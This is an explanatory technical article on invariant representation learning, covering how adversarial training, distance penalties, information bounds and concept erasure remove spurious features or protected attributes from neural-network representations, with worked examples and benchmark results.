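# Invariant representation learning against spurious features: adversarial methods and how they fail

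## What is a spurious feature, and why remove it from a representation?

Invariant representation learning is a family of machine-learning methods for building classifiers whose predictions do not depend on a chosen property of the input, such as the background of a photograph, the hospital that took a scan or the gender of a loan applicant. The methods try to remove information about that property from the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its answer, so that the final prediction cannot use it.

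A neural classifier can be divided into two parts. An encoder f turns the input X (an image, a sentence, a row of census data) into a vector of numbers, the representation R = f(X). A classifier head c, often a single layer, turns R into a predicted label Ŷ = c(R), which should match the true label Y. Ordinary training adjusts both parts to minimise the loss, a numerical penalty for bad predictions, averaged over the training examples. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it is the usual baseline for other training methods.

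ERM rewards any pattern that lowers the training loss, even one that doesn't hold on other data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) presents the field's stock example as a thought experiment, in which most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can get a low training loss by separating green landscapes from beige ones, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that real networks make this mistake too. The grass is a spurious feature, meaning a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but does not reliably predict it elsewhere.

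Some of these correlations exist in the world, and others come from how people collected the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates both with birds. Waterbirds spend more time near water than landbirds do, so the correlation with background would remain even in a perfect sample. If only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature, that correlation is an accident of sampling, and a better sample would remove it.

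"Spurious" has more than one meaning, though. In statistics it means non-causal, but non-causal correlations can be reliable. For example, tidal range and brightness at night are correlated because the moon's phase drives both. Bell and Wang (2024), who use this example in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that very few of the 65 papers they first coded relied on a causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, would not generalise, would not be used by a human, or would cause harm if used. A correlation can have one of these problems without the others, so a method that addresses one may not address the rest.

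Three more terms name what people want to remove, all written Z here. A nuisance variable is irrelevant to the task, like the lighting in a photograph when the task is to recognise a face. A protected attribute is one that should not affect a decision, for reasons of fairness, such as an applicant's gender in a credit decision. A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital. Bell and Wang describe a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues in which a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays had learned to detect the metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image. The token's position differed slightly between hospitals, so it indicated which hospital an image came from, and the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

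### Colored MNIST

A clear example is a toy dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. They gave digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the label 1, then flipped each label with probability 0.25. Digit shape therefore matches the final label 75% of the time in every domain. To choose each image's colour, they copied the final label and flipped the copy with probability 0.2 in one training domain, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test domain. They coloured the image red if the result was 1 and green if it was 0.

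Two simple rules for guessing the label then score as follows.

| Rule | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Training domains pooled | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer by colour | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Answer by digit shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

On the training data, colour is the better feature, and ERM learns to use it. The ERM network of Arjovsky and colleagues scored 87.4% in the training domains but 17.1% in the test domain, far worse than guessing. The same network trained on greyscale versions of the images scored 73.5% in the training domains and 73.0% in the test domain. The network trained on colour images probably also memorised some of them, because the random label flips prevent any rule from beating 85% on fresh images from the pooled training domains.

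Colour is 80% reliable in one training domain and 90% reliable in the other, while shape is equally reliable in both. This difference is the only evidence in the training data that colour is the feature to distrust, and it is lost when the two domains are pooled. A learner therefore needs additional information, either a record of which domain each example came from or labels for Z, which a person must first identify. Invariant risk minimisation, the method the paper introduces, uses the domain records. Most methods that remove a variable from a representation use labels for Z.

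### Why work on the representation

Deleting Z from the data would be simpler, but it often fails. Edwards and Storkey (2015) point out in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* that if other columns of a table correlate with gender, information about gender still reaches the decision after the gender column is deleted. Photographs have no separate column for the background, so it can't be deleted this way.

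Removing the examples that contain a spurious feature can create a new one. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) studied datasets of sentence pairs in which a model must predict whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the second sentences to fit a given label, and they often wrote contradictions by just adding a negation. If every contradiction containing "no" is removed, the word remains in the other two classes and becomes a new clue to them.

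So researchers turned to R. The argument for doing so is short. Suppose R is statistically independent of Z, written R ⊥ Z, meaning that the distribution of R is the same whatever value Z takes. The head computes its answer from R and nothing else. Then for every head c, every label y and every value z,

P(c(R) = y | Z = z) = P(c(R) = y).

If R contains no information about Z, no classifier built on R can use Z, however powerful it is and whatever it predicts. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) states a version of this as a theorem about fairness. The guarantee holds only if the classifier has no other input that reveals Z, and if R is independent of Z in the data the classifier is used on, not only in the encoder's training data.

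The same requirement can be stated in information theory. The entropy H(Z) measures uncertainty about the value of Z, and H(Z | R) measures the uncertainty that remains once R is known. Their difference, the mutual information I(R; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | R), is zero exactly when R and Z are independent. Because exact independence is a very strong condition, Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, add the mutual information to the training loss as a penalty instead of requiring it to be zero.

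Independence is also not useful on its own, because an encoder that outputs the same vector for every input satisfies it, as Edwards and Storkey note. A useful method must therefore keep R predictive of Y while removing Z. In adversarial training, the best-known approach, a second network is trained to predict Z from R, and the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail.

### Two kinds of independence

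Colored MNIST shows why "no trace of Z" is a stricter requirement than it sounds. The table below covers 4,000 images, half from each training domain, with equal numbers of each label. The counts follow from the dataset's definition, and the last two columns describe the rule that predicts the label from digit shape and ignores colour.

| True label Y | Colour Z | Images | Shape rule answers 1 | Share |
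|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | 1,700 | 1,275 | 75% |
| 1 | green | 300 | 225 | 75% |
| 0 | red | 300 | 75 | 25% |
| 0 | green | 1,700 | 425 | 25% |

Among images labelled 1, the rule predicts 1 for 75% of the red ones and 75% of the green ones. Among images labelled 0, it predicts 1 for 25% of each colour. The prediction is therefore independent of colour once the label is fixed. This property is called conditional invariance, written Ŷ ⊥ Z | Y.

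Across both labels, the rule predicts 1 for 1,350 of the 2,000 red images (67.5%) but only 650 of the 2,000 green ones (32.5%). The prediction and the colour are therefore dependent, so the rule fails marginal invariance, Ŷ ⊥ Z, even though it doesn't use colour. This happens because red images more often have the label 1, so a rule that is any good at identifying 1s will find more of them among the red images.

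A representation that held only the digit's shape would also let an observer guess the colour 67.5% of the time, against 50% by chance. Removing colour completely, in the marginal sense, would therefore damage the shape information. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) note in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that the two conditions are generally incompatible, so one has to choose between them. They aim for a third property, counterfactual invariance, which requires that changing Z would not have changed the prediction for any individual example.

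### Fairness, domain adaptation and nuisance variation

People came to the idea of removal from different directions, and what they wanted from it was not the same.

Edwards and Storkey aimed for fairness. They call a decision fair when it is marginally independent of the protected attribute, which for a yes-or-no decision means P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0). This is called demographic parity or statistical parity. Working on the representation appealed to them partly because one party could make R fair and leave another free to build the most accurate predictor on top. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, consider the case where third parties with unknown objectives will use the representation. They also pair other definitions of fairness with other training objectives. One of those definitions, equalised odds, requires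 error rates to be the same across groups, which is equivalent to conditional invariance. In this fairness work, success means that predictions satisfy the chosen criterion, and some loss of accuracy may be acceptable.

Domain adaptation instead aims for accuracy in a new domain. The developer has labelled data from a source domain and some data, usually unlabelled, from the target domain where the model will be used. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) let Z be the domain itself and train features that predict the label on source data but do not reveal which domain an example came from. They drew on theory suggesting that good transfer requires such features. Domain generalisation is harder because the learner gets labelled data from several training domains but no data from the test domain (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*,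 2020). The model must therefore predict out of distribution, meaning on data drawn from a different distribution than its training data, without having seen any examples from that distribution.

The remaining motive is robustness to nuisance variation. In *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017) removed lighting from the representation of face photographs and the source language from the representation of sentences for translation. In *Unified Adversarial Invariance*, Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues (2019) argue for removal over the more common remedy of training on artificially altered copies of the data. A network trained on extra lighting conditions learns to handle those conditions but may still fail on others. They expected a network whose representation excludes lighting to handle even lighting that was absent from its training data,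 though whether it does must be tested empirically.

Xie and colleagues treat all of this as one problem, with domain adaptation as the special case in which Z is the domain and only the source has labels. That is mathematically reasonable, but their analysis also separates two situations, and the difference matters in practice. Lighting has nothing to do with who is in a photograph, so an ideal encoder can discard it without losing accuracy. Age and gender correlate with savings or credit ratings in the data, so removing them competes with predicting the label. The spurious features in Colored MNIST and the cow photographs resemble both, because the developer wants to remove them to improve accuracy in other settings, as with a nuisance variable, but they correlate with the label in training, as a protected attribute often does.

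### Three recurring datasets and a score

Average accuracy can hide reliance on a spurious feature, because most test examples usually follow the same correlation as the training data. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) therefore groups examples by each combination of label and Z, and reports worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any group. In Colored MNIST, the colour rule averages 85% accuracy on the training domains, but its worst-group accuracy is zero because it gets every green image labelled 1 wrong. The shape rule scores 75% on both measures.

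Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background, and only 56 images show a waterbird on land. A network trained with ERM averaged 97.3% accuracy on test images weighted to the training proportions, but only 60.0% on its worst group. Its training accuracy was 100% in every group, so it had fitted the rare cases but learned nothing from them that generalized well.

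MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs. Gururangan and colleagues found that a simple text classifier given only the second sentence still got about 53% right, against about 35% for always giving the most common answer. Here Z indicates whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". In the training counts from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), 11,158 of the 14,671 pairs with such a word are contradictions, or 76%, compared with 30% of the pairs without one. Sagawa and colleagues measured 82.5% average and 65.7% worst-group accuracy for a language model trained with ERM.

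Camelyon17 tests domain generalisation across real hospitals. The task is to say whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. The version in the *WILDS* benchmark collection (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) has patches from five hospitals, which probably differ mostly in how they stain their slides. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports 302,436 training patches from three hospitals and 85,054 test patches from another. Each set has equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, so the usual score is plain average accuracy at the unseen hospital.

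## How does adversarial training hide a variable from a representation?

Adversarial training adds a network, called the adversary a, that takes the representation R and outputs a probability for each possible value of Z. It trains alongside the encoder f and the classifier head c. After training, the developer discards the adversary and keeps the encoder and classifier head.

Edwards and Storkey trace the idea of training a representation against a predictor to a 1991 report by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who wanted each component of a representation to be unpredictable from the rest. The idea became popular in 2014 with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces synthetic images and another learns to tell them from real ones. Later that year, Ganin and Lempitsky's *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* applied it to domain adaptation, with Z as the domain, and introduced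 a simple way to implement it in ordinary software. Ganin and colleagues extended the work in 2015 and named the method the domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN. Inspired by DANN, Edwards and Storkey replaced the domain with a protected attribute. In 2017 Xie and colleagues generalized the method to any labelled attribute.

### One training step

Ganin and Lempitsky trained DANN on batches of 128 images, half from the labelled source domain and half from the unlabelled target domain.

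In the forward pass, the encoder computes R for all 128 images. The head predicts labels for the source images, which gives the label loss L_Y. The adversary predicts the domain of every image, which gives the domain loss L_Z, the average of −log(probability assigned to the true domain).

The backward pass computes gradients. A gradient records, for each weight, how fast a loss would rise if that weight increased, and ordinary training moves every weight a small step the other way. The gradient of L_Z flows back through the adversary until it reaches R. At this point Ganin and Lempitsky insert a gradient reversal layer. In the forward pass the layer copies its input unchanged. In the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by −λ, where λ is a positive number that the developer chooses. With θ for each network's weights and μ for the learning rate (the step size), the updates are

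θ_c ← θ_c − μ ∂L_Y/∂θ_c

θ_a ← θ_a − μ ∂L_Z/∂θ_a

θ_f ← θ_f − μ (∂L_Y/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_Z/∂θ_f).

The head and the adversary each lower their own loss. The encoder lowers L_Y and raises L_Z. Without the minus sign, the encoder would lower L_Z too, and the two domains would move further apart in R.

Suppose R is a single number and the adversary estimates the probability that Z = 1 as σ(uR), where u is the adversary's only weight and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For an example with Z = 1, R = 2 and u = 1, the adversary assigns the correct value a probability of 0.88. The gradient of its loss with respect to u is −0.24, so the adversary's update raises u, which increases that probability. The gradient with respect to R is −0.12, meaning that a larger R would make Z easier to predict. Reversal turns this gradient into +0.12λ, so the encoder's weights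 change to lower R. For an example with Z = 0 and R = −2, the same arithmetic raises R, so the two groups move towards each other.

Early in training, the adversary's predictions are poor and its gradients are mostly noise, so Ganin and Lempitsky started λ at 0 and raised it towards 1 on a fixed schedule. It reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 by the halfway point.

The first results were good on some image tasks. With MNIST digits as the source and the same digits blended into patches of colour photographs as the target, adversarial training raised target accuracy from 57.5% to 81.5%, compared with 98.9% for a network trained on labelled target images. It did not help when the source was MNIST and the target was photographs of house numbers. Ganin and colleagues also tested twelve source–target pairs of Amazon product reviews, where each domain is a type of product and the task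 is to tell good ratings from bad ones. DANN beat an otherwise identical network on nine pairs, and a statistical test gave a 0.87 probability that it was the better method. But average accuracy across the twelve pairs was only 0.2 percentage points higher with the adversary, at 76.3% compared with 76.1%.

### Keeping the two sides in balance

In the one-number example, if u grows to 5, the adversary assigns the true value a probability of 0.99995, and the gradient that reaches R shrinks to about −0.0002. The encoder then gets almost no signal, even though R reveals Z nearly perfectly. If u is 0, the adversary is guessing and the gradient on R is exactly zero. Edwards and Storkey say the key issue in the procedure is that an adversary gives weak gradients when it is too good and uninformative ones when it is too poor.

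One remedy is to train the encoder to lower the loss the adversary would have if the values of Z were swapped, instead of reversing the adversary's gradient. With u = 5, the gradient on R is then about 5 instead of 0.0002, and it has the same direction as the reversed gradient. Ganin and Lempitsky tried this and saw no significant improvement on their tasks.

Another option is to alternate between updating the adversary and updating the rest of the model. Edwards and Storkey update only the adversary on one batch and only the rest on the next. Madras and colleagues also alternate. Alternation lets the developer give one side extra steps or skip its turn. Edwards and Storkey tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy passed about 90% and pausing the encoder when it fell below about 60%, which sometimes helped. Xie and colleagues acknowledged this advantage but chose gradient reversal because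 earlier work on classifying sentiment across languages had found it easier to optimise.

Neither scheme guarantees that a given step makes Z harder to predict, since the label gradient may push the encoder the other way more strongly. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) addresses this by subtracting from the label gradient its component along the adversary's gradient. To a first approximation, what remains of the label gradient neither helps nor hurts the adversary, so it no longer counteracts the reversed term.

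A deeper source of instability is that the encoder and adversary don't minimise a shared loss. In ordinary training, all the weights move downhill on a single loss, so a small enough step makes progress. In adversarial training, the weights can circle a solution without settling on it. For example, suppose the encoder is a single number x and the adversary a single number y. The encoder minimises ½x² + kxy − ½y² and the adversary maximises it, so k measures how strongly they affect each other. The solution is x = y = 0, but simultaneous gradient steps approach it only if the learning rate is below 2/(1 + k²), which is 2 when k = 0 but only about 0.02 when k = 10.

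Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, proved a related result for gradient reversal itself by treating the encoder, head and adversary as three players in a game. Gradient descent can lose its guarantee of converging to a nearby equilibrium unless the learning rate stays below a bound. Replacing it with Runge–Kutta methods, which evaluate the gradient several times per step to follow a curved path more closely, improved results by up to 3.5% in less than half the training iterations. Some of DANN's disappointing results may therefore come from the optimiser rather than the idea behind the method.

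### What a perfect adversary makes the encoder do

Suppose these difficulties are solved. What kind of representation does the method then aim for? Xie and colleagues answered this for their general version, which is the game

min over f and c, max over a, of E[−log q_c(Y | R) + γ log q_a(Z | R)].

Here q_c is the probability the head assigns to the true label, q_a is the probability the adversary assigns to the true value of Z, and E is the average over the data. The expression is L_Y − γL_Z, so γ corresponds to λ in DANN. Unlike in DANN, every example has a label and Z can take many values.

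Xie and colleagues also give the encoder Z, the variable to be removed, as an input, so that R = f(X, Z). They reason that the encoder can then correct for Z, for example by brightening a photograph when Z marks it as dark, or by interpreting "gift" as "poison" when Z marks the sentence as German. Zhang and colleagues show this kind of correction in the weights of a toy model. Its inputs are Z itself and a number u equal to Z plus random noise, part of which carries real information about the label. Ordinary training gave the score 0.7u + 0.7Z. Deleting Z from the inputs would not remove its influence, because u also contains Z. With an adversary, the score became 0.6u − 0.6Z + 0.6, which depends only on u − Z, and that difference is independent of Z. This approach requires Z to be known when the model is in use.

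To see what the game optimises, hold the encoder fixed and consider one value r of the representation. Let p(z | r) be the true probability that Z = z among examples with that representation. If the adversary outputs q(z | r), its expected loss there is

−Σ_z p(z | r) log q(z | r) = H(Z | R = r) + KL(p ‖ q).

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The best possible adversary therefore outputs the true probabilities, and its average loss is H(Z | R). The same argument gives the best possible head a loss of H(Y | R). Substituting both leaves a problem for the encoder alone:

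minimise H(Y | R) − γ H(Z | R).

The encoder should leave as little uncertainty as possible about Y and as much as possible about Z. In terms of mutual information, and because no encoder can change H(Y) or H(Z), this is the same as

maximise I(R; Y) − γ I(R; Z).

Including a feature in R improves the objective only if it adds more than γ bits of information about Y for each bit it adds about Z.

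*Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2018) proves an equivalent result for domains. With a perfect adversary and equally weighted domains, the encoder minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the domains' distributions of R, a measure of difference that is zero only when all the distributions are identical.

A real adversary is imperfect, and the error runs in an unhelpful direction. Wang, Koike-Akino and Erdogmus (2018), in *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders*, use the inequality

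I(R; Z) ≥ H(Z) − L_Z,

with equality only for a perfect adversary. The encoder pushes down the right-hand side, which is a lower bound on the information it is supposed to remove. It can do so by removing Z, or by storing Z in a form that this adversary fails to decode. As *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns, a stronger opponent might then still recover it.

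For this reason, Madras and colleagues want the strongest possible adversary, and they prove that its advantage limits how differently any yes-or-no classifier built on R can treat two groups. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" for 70% of one group and 40% of the other. Using its answer to guess the group gives an advantage of 30 percentage points, and the best adversary does at least as well. If the best adversary's advantage is small, the limit is tight, and it also applies to classifiers that other people train on R later for other purposes.

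### When hiding Z costs accuracy

When an attribute is independent of Y, as lighting is, one representation can optimize both terms of the objective, whatever the value of γ. Xie and colleagues call this the win-win equilibrium. When the attribute is correlated with Y, as age and gender are in their data, the two terms conflict, and γ sets the trade-off between them.

The win-win case requires slightly more than independence between Y and Z. Suppose Y is identity, Z is lighting, and half the photographs are too dark for anyone to be recognisable. An encoder that keeps all the information it can about identity will produce representations that identify people in the bright photographs but leave their identity uncertain in the dark ones, and this difference reveals the lighting. Preserving Y and hiding Z are fully compatible if the encoder can recover Y equally well under every value of Z.

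The competing case is easiest to see with numbers. Let Y and Z be binary, each with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, and let them agree in 90% of examples. Suppose the input contains enough information to determine Y exactly. A representation that simply states the label, R = Y, leaves no uncertainty about Y. It leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about Z, which is the entropy of a 90/10 split. A constant representation leaves one full bit of uncertainty about each. Their scores on the objective, where lower is better, are

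R = Y: 0 − 0.469γ

R constant: 1 − γ.

The constant scores lower when 0.531γ is greater than 1, so for γ above about 1.88, a useless representation scores better than a perfect one under the objective. Whenever the input determines Y, the same comparison gives a threshold of H(Y)/I(Y; Z). This threshold goes to infinity as Y and Z become independent, which is the win-win case.

An encoder has more than these two options, however. Take 1,000 examples from this population. In 450 both variables are 1, in 450 both are 0, in 50 only Y is 1, and in 50 only Z is 1. An encoder that can tell these cases apart could use three codes:

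| Code | Examples it covers | What it reveals about Y | Share with Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The 50 with only Y = 1, plus 50 with both 1 | Y = 1 | 50% |
| B | The 50 with only Z = 1, plus 50 with both 0 | Y = 0 | 50% |
| C | The remaining 800 | Nothing | 50% |

Half the examples in each code have Z = 1 and half have Z = 0, so R is independent of Z. R still identifies the label of 200 examples. Its score is 0.8 − γ, which is always better than the score of a constant representation and better than that of R = Y once γ exceeds about 1.51. A head using R would be right 60% of the time, including correct guesses on code C.

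No prediction independent of Z can be more than 60% accurate here. A classifier whose predictions are independent of Z predicts 1 for the same share t of each group. Among examples with Z = 1, 90% have the label 1, so it errs on at least |0.9 − t| of them. Among examples with Z = 0, it errs on at least |t − 0.1|. These two error rates add up to at least 0.8, and the groups are the same size, so the overall error is at least 40%. A perfect adversary with a large γ would therefore lower a classifier's accuracy from 100% to 60%, even with every network working as designed.

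### Letting the adversary see the label

One way out is to give the adversary the true label Y along with R. It can then predict Z from Y at no effort, and the encoder gains nothing by hiding what Y already reveals. With perfect networks the problem becomes

minimise H(Y | R) − γ H(Z | R, Y),

which penalises only the information about Z that R adds to the label. In the 90% example, R = Y now scores −0.469γ and a constant scores 1 − 0.469γ. The perfect representation wins at every γ. An attacker could still guess Z from it with 90% accuracy, and this version of the method permits that.

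Zhang and colleagues proved the corresponding result for an adversary that sees the model's prediction Ŷ and the true label. If the adversary is as good as possible, and it still can't bring its loss below H(Z | Y), then the prediction satisfies conditional invariance, Ŷ ⊥ Z | Y. Dropping Y from the adversary's input and replacing H(Z | Y) with H(Z) gives marginal invariance instead. A single change to the adversary's input therefore switches the method from one goal to the other. (Which goal is right depends on how the data came about.)

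Madras and colleagues use the same technique for equalised odds. They average the adversary's error separately over each combination of group and label, so that a rare combination counts as much as a common one. Without this separate averaging, the 100 examples above where Y and Z disagree would have little influence on the adversary.

When the variable to hide is the domain, Li and colleagues train a separate adversary for each class, because domains may contain the classes in different proportions. If tumours are more common at one hospital than another, an adversary that isn't given the label can identify the hospital from anything that indicates a tumour, and the encoder is pushed to discard information it needs for classification. Separate adversaries avoid this, but they may overfit to classes with few examples. Li and colleagues therefore add another adversary trained on all classes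 together, with the examples weighted so that every class is equally common in every domain.

In domain adaptation, the target examples have no labels to give the adversary. *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2017) uses the head's predictions instead. The simplest version concatenates these predictions with R. The method depends on the predictions being reasonably accurate in the target domain, where the head was trained without labels.

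### The results of 2017

Xie and colleagues compared the marginal version, in which the adversary sees only R, with methods that don't use an adversary. Learning Fair Representations assigns people to clusters that reveal little about the protected attribute. The variational fair autoencoder and the plain neural network in the last row both penalise a statistical distance between groups.

| Task | Variable removed | Xie and colleagues | Earlier methods |
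|---|---|---|---|
| Credit rating (German, 1,000 people) | Gender | 74.4% | 72.7% (fair autoencoder), 72.3% (clusters) |
| Income above $50,000 (Adult, 45,222 people) | Age | 84.4% | 81.3% (fair autoencoder), 82.3% (clusters) |
| Identity from a face photograph | Lighting | 89% | 85% (fair autoencoder), 82% (neural network) |

These were improvements for the time, although on the German data the gap between the adversarial method and the fair autoencoder was about 17 people in 1,000. On a third fairness dataset, about hospital stays, every method did barely better than always giving the most common answer.

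Xie and colleagues also measured accuracy on people who go against the correlation. For each label, they took the group in which that label is less common, measured accuracy there, and averaged over the labels. The adversarial model scored 78.8% on Adult and 67.6% on German, compared with 74.8% and 64.8% for a model without fairness constraints. Its overall accuracy was similar to or lower than that model's. They had set γ to 1, and the results are roughly what one would hope for in a competing case with a moderate penalty for encoding Z.

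The face experiment is closer to a win-win case. It used 190 training photographs, one of each of 38 people under each of five lighting conditions, and 1,096 test photographs. A classifier could identify the lighting from the original images 96% of the time and from the learned representation 57% of the time. The fair autoencoder also reduced this to 57%, so the adversarial method did better only at recognising people. Guessing among five equally common conditions would be right 20% of the time, which suggests that much of the lighting information survived. The published comparison doesn't include the same network trained without an adversary, so we can't tell from it how much the adversary contributed to the 89% accuracy in recognising people.

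The translation experiment did include that check. The task was to translate French and German into English, with the source language as Z. The system scored 36.1 for French and 28.1 for German on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. Removing only the adversary lowered the scores to 35.3 and 27.6. Xie and colleagues had to use a recurrent network as the adversary, which reads the representation of a sentence word by word, because simpler feedforward adversaries did not work.

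## How else can a representation be made invariant?

An adversary measures how much R reveals about Z, but the accuracy of that measurement depends on how well the adversary is trained. Several methods replace the adversary with a formula. Some add the formula to the training loss, and others apply it to a finished representation.

### Distance penalties

Suppose Z has two values, which divide the data into two groups. If the representation R is independent of Z, it has the same distribution in both groups, so a developer can add a distance between the two distributions to the loss to encourage independence.

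CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares the groups' covariance matrices C, usually together with their means m:

‖m₁ − m₀‖² + ‖C₁ − C₀‖².

This is zero whenever the groups agree on averages, spreads and pairwise correlations, even if they differ in other ways.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel k(r, r′), which is a measure of how similar two representations are:

MMD² = E k(R₁, R₁′) + E k(R₀, R₀′) − 2 E k(R₁, R₀).

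The primes mark a second independent draw, so the formula compares similarity within groups with similarity between them. If k is the dot product, MMD² is the squared distance between the two groups' means. With a Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖r − r′‖²/2σ²), MMD² is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

For example, let R be a single number. In one group it is −1 or +1, equally often. In the other it is 0 three quarters of the time, and −2 or +2 an eighth of the time each. Both groups have mean 0 and variance 1, so CORAL's penalty is zero, even though the absolute value of R determines Z. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD² is above zero whenever two distributions differ, but it can be too small to measure. Here it is 0.148 with σ = 1 and about 0.00000002 with σ = 10, which no realistic batch of data could distinguish from zero.

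MMD was the statistical distance in both the fair autoencoder and the neural network that Xie and colleagues compared with their adversarial method, as Jaiswal and colleagues note. It suits a Z with few values. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) also handles a continuous Z. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain it as a search for a function of R and a function of Z that vary together. R² may covary with Z, for instance, when R does not. HSIC adds up the squared strengths of all the relationships that the kernels can express. Its estimate from n examples is

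HSIC = trace(K J L J) / n²,

where K and L hold the kernel similarities between every pair of examples, in R and in Z, and J subtracts the averages. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the value for the whole population is zero exactly when R and Z are independent.

If Z is 0 or 1 and its kernel is the product zz′, then HSIC equals p²(1 − p)² MMD², where p is the share of examples with Z = 1. The factor p²(1 − p)² is 1/16 when the groups are equal in size but about 0.0001 when one group makes up 1% of the data, so in the second case the same difference between groups adds almost nothing to the loss.

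### An upper bound on the information

Moyer and colleagues derived a penalty that bounds I(R; Z) from above, whereas an adversary's loss bounds it from below. Their encoder adds random noise to its output and sees Z only through X, so

I(R; Z) = I(R; X) − H(X | Z) + H(X | R, Z).

No encoder can change the middle term, H(X | Z). To estimate the last term, H(X | R, Z), the method trains a decoder that reconstructs X from R and Z together. The decoder's average loss is never below H(X | R, Z), so lowering the sum of I(R; X) and that loss lowers an upper bound on the information R leaks about Z. Lowering I(R; X) compresses R, while lowering the decoder's loss keeps what reconstruction needs. Since the decoder receives Z anyway, storing Z in R would raise I(R; X) without improving the reconstruction.

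Suppose X consists of two independent coin flips, Z and U. If R = U, the formula gives 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 bits. If R holds both flips, it gives 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 bit. A poor decoder whose loss is 0.3 bits too high would make R = U look as if it leaked 0.3 bits. This overestimate is safer than a poor adversary's error, which underestimates the leak. But nobody knows H(X | Z) for photographs or text, so a developer can lower this penalty without knowing how much information about Z remains in R.

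Moyer and colleagues concluded that an adversary is unnecessary because a single loss can replace it. They also concluded that an adversary is sometimes counterproductive, because the encoder gets misleading gradients when the adversary is not at its optimum. They tested this by training new attackers on frozen representations. On the Adult income data, with gender as Z, they found the following.

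| Method | Accuracy on income | Attacker's accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 75.2% | 67.5% |
| Fair autoencoder (MMD) | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| Adversarial method of Xie and colleagues | 83.1% | 88.8% |
| Information bound | 84.2% | 77.6% |

The new method halved the leakage without losing accuracy, though an attacker still beat chance by 10 percentage points. On the much smaller German credit data, the methods performed about equally well. The evidence that adversarial training is unnecessary is stronger than the evidence that it is counterproductive. Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce the low leakage that Xie and colleagues had reported, and their own adversarial runs got stuck in poor solutions, so the comparison may partly reflect how they trained the baseline.

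### Erasing a variable after training

The methods so far require training the encoder, but a developer often has only its output, such as vectors from a large language model. *Concept erasure* edits those vectors instead.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict Z from R, takes the classifier's weight vector w, and removes the component of R along w:

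R ← R − w (w·R)/(w·w).

That classifier now gives every example the same score. Another linear classifier may still succeed using a different direction, so INLP trains a new one on the edited vectors, removes the direction it uses, and repeats until no linear classifier beats guessing. On GloVe word vectors, a linear classifier separating male-associated from female-associated words was 100% accurate before INLP and 49.3% accurate after 35 rounds. A neural network with one hidden layer was still 85.0% accurate after those rounds.

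*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection, along the difference between the two groups' means, protected gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds and disturbed the remaining structure less. *LEACE* (2023) explains why by proving that no linear predictor can beat a constant one if and only if the groups have the same mean, which is equivalent to every component of R having zero covariance with Z. One direction of the proof follows from convexity. For a convex loss, such as log loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a group is at least its loss at the group's mean, so if all the means are equal, the predictor does no better than one that always gives its output at that mean.

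Many edits make the means equal. The method, also called LEACE, makes the smallest one, measured by average squared distance. For a binary Z, let m be the mean of R, Σ its covariance matrix and v its covariance with Z. When Σ is invertible, the formula reduces to

R′ = R − v · [vᵀΣ⁻¹(R − m)] / [vᵀΣ⁻¹v].

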